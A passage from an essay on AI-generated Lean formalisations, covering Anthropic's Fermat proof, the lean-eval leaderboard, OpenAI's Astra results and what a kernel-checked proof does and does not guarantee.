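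Trail of Bits' joke proof of the same theorem would have failed Anthropic's build because it uses an extra axiom. The fixes in Lean 4.34.0 matter more, because they came out after Anthropic's checks and one of the faults they removed also affected nanoda. A recheck with current versions would therefore be worth the six hours. A failure would be surprising, since the agents were following an argument that specialists had already accepted, so they did not need a kernel fault to prove a true theorem.

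Large projects like this may become more common. Anthropic's researchers also had agents on three personal Claude subscriptions formalise Vinogradov's theorem, which states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. The agents finished in three days.

### A leaderboard with one test

Lean's formalisation leaderboard, lean-eval, uses Comparator as its only test of a solution. Its problems are hard theorems, usually with a known informal proof, that can be stated mostly with mathlib's definitions and perhaps a page of extra ones. The organisers review each problem before adding it, and they prepared many of them with help from AI systems, including Harmonic's Aristotle. They usually dropped a problem as too easy if Aristotle could solve it from a single request, which puts Aristotle at a disadvantage in the ranking.

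Anyone can submit a solution, and if Comparator accepts it, the score goes up. The organisers say they do not measure whether the code is readable or reusable. In a June 2026 version of the leaderboard, Lean listed Seed Prover, from the Chinese company ByteDance, first with 45 solved problems. These included Brouwer's fixed-point theorem and the existence of Nash equilibria, a basic result in game theory.

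No person marks the solutions, so their value depends on whether the problems are stated correctly. One solved problem asks for a proof that there are two pairs of linked loops that cannot be deformed into each other. The organisers added their own definition of "can be deformed" to those in mathlib. If that definition were too strict, so that hardly any two pairs counted as deformable, the theorem would be trivial and Comparator would still award the point. Every prover on the leaderboard would be using the same definition, so comparing their solutions might not reveal the error. The review of new problems is meant to prevent this.

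### OpenAI's results with and without Lean

Two OpenAI releases show what a certificate changes in practice. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, February 2026) presents an internal model's attempts at ten research problems, which mathematicians had set to test whether AI systems could produce checkable proofs. OpenAI called its submissions "proof attempts" and noted that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

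On 1 August OpenAI announced that a version of Astra, then unreleased, had solved ten problems open for at least a decade, including Erdős problems 146 and 180. Quartz (2026) reports that the release consisted of a 249-page manuscript and Lean proofs of all ten results. OpenAI explains in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that its staff helped to write the manuscripts and formalise the proofs, and takes responsibility for their correctness.

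| | February's attempts | August's results |
|---|---|---|
| What a sceptic has to read | ten complete arguments | ten formal statements and their definitions |
| What he can leave to a machine | very little | every step of the proofs |
| What happens if the written argument has a gap | the result is in doubt | the theorem stands, but its explanation needs repair |

The certificates also mean that the model's failures have little bearing on whether the ten theorems are true. OpenAI put the cost at under $2,000 for each solved problem, but Willison (2026) pointed out that the company did not say how many other problems it had paid to attempt without success. That number would matter a great deal if the proofs were informal, because every extra attempt is another chance to produce a convincing but invalid argument. Since the proofs are formal, the number is mainly evidence about the model's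 ability.

The absence of `sorry` from the files does not rule out problems with the axioms or the statements, so Quartz is too quick to take it to mean that every step is verified. A judge should run Comparator with statements that OpenAI did not write, such as those that Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures collection provides for some Erdős problems.

Some claims can't have a certificate. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that when OpenAI released Astra in September, it claimed the model had resolved long-standing problems or made "substantial progress" on them. A kernel can check a particular theorem, but a specialist has to judge whether that theorem is substantial progress.

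A kernel also cannot check whether a theorem is new. Claude produced a result about the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers, and its agents downloaded 54 papers to check whether anyone had already proved it. Two mathematicians employed by Anthropic, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, then examined how the result related to earlier work. Meanwhile, another employee worked with Claude on a Lean version, which passes Comparator.

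### Does the paper match the formal proof?

A Lean proof of a theorem may use a different argument from the paper's, or fill a gap that the paper still has. The Lean files for OpenAI's manuscript therefore guarantee only that its ten main results are true, provided the formal statements match those in the manuscript. Someone who wants to use one of the manuscript's methods in other work still has to read the part that explains it.

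Even the prover may not have an accurate description of its own proof. During the Fermat project, the agents proved a step that depends on work by Barry Mazur, who published two relevant papers, in 1977 and 1978. After a human reviewer remarked on the argument a few hours later, an agent reread the finished statements to find out which of Mazur's arguments the proof had followed. It concluded that the proof used the 1977 argument, although it believed that people usually cite the one from 1978. The kernel could check the proof without this information, but a historian or a student would want it.

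### Can others build on the result?

Buzzard thinks AI formalisations are now "robust enough to be built upon". The Fermat proof supports this view, since thousands of its theorems rest on earlier ones. Reuse by other people is harder. Anthropic asked Claude what would keep its proof out of mathlib, and published the answer.

The proof contains versions of famous theorems by Ribet, Mazur and others, but only for the special cases that Fermat's Last Theorem needs. The repository's documentation warns readers not to cite them as formalisations of the general theorems. About two in five of the theorem statements in the files are exact copies of another, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. The published files have no comments because the team removed the agents' comments, which mixed mathematics with bookkeeping.

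The files are also fragile. Moving them from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 changed 26 percent of the proof files, and 19 percent needed individual repairs. A judge who wants only the verdict can avoid this work by keeping the exported proof, but a mathematician who wants to prove something further with the same definitions can't.

Buzzard's own project has the opposite priorities. Its current phase runs until 2029 and will still assume some deep results from the 1980s, but people review every contribution and write the general parts to mathlib's standard so that others can use them. Claude suggested that people developing such parts use its files as a reference, which seems sensible.

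### How much mathematics Lean can state

In 2026 Lean's developers counted more than 270,000 theorems in mathlib, from over 750 contributors. That is still a small part of mathematics, with gaps in both elementary and advanced subjects. When DeepMind prepared for the 2024 Olympiad, mathlib lacked basic school geometry notions such as the circle inscribed in a triangle, so the team had no practical way to state many of the geometry problems. For Fermat's Last Theorem, the agents had to define modular curves and many other standard objects of modern number theory.

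Missing definitions affect the judge more than missing proofs do. The prover can prove a missing lemma and the kernel will check it, but if the statement uses a notion that mathlib lacks, somebody has to define it, and the judge has to read that definition without being able to rely on anyone else's experience with it. Fermat's Last Theorem avoided this problem because the new objects occur only in its proof, whereas a theorem about modular curves would have them in its statement. Lean-eval also mostly avoids it by choosing problems that mathlib can nearly state already, so high scores there don't show that AI provers can be trusted in fields that still lack definitions.

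### Is a checked proof enough?

Buzzard expects automatic formalisation to find errors in the existing literature, reduce referees' work, and check mathematics written by language models, which now takes people great effort. The Live Science opinion piece *AI just verified a proof that earned one of math's most prestigious* argues that the sphere-packing proofs are now more certain than any team of specialists could have made them by reading them. That is fair for the steps of the proofs, though people still had to choose the definitions.

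Mathematicians who maintain libraries want more than correctness. Mathlib's rules for contributors state that "it is essential that you understand all the content written by an AI". Maintainers will have to repair the code for years, and a proof that nobody understands is difficult to repair or generalise. Anthropic, which has an interest in promoting its proof, also thinks that a formal proof should not replace an explanation for human readers, but adds that formal proofs may be the only practical way to keep up with the amount of mathematics AI systems produce.

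The Liquid Tensor Experiment suggests that people can check a proof before they understand it. Peter Scholze, who had proved the theorem, still had "small lingering doubts" about it. According to Lean's developers, Johan Commelin's team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it, using Lean as a guide. Scholze later described Lean as an assistant for finding one's way through the thick jungle of the proof. But people wrote that formalisation step by step and could learn from each step Lean rejected. Someone who receives 13 million finished lines has not had that experience and would have to get the explanation some other way.

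A judge needs that explanation only if he wants to know more than whether the theorem is true, such as which hypotheses matter or whether the method would work elsewhere. An AI system can write one for him, but he has to assess it as he would any other informal argument.
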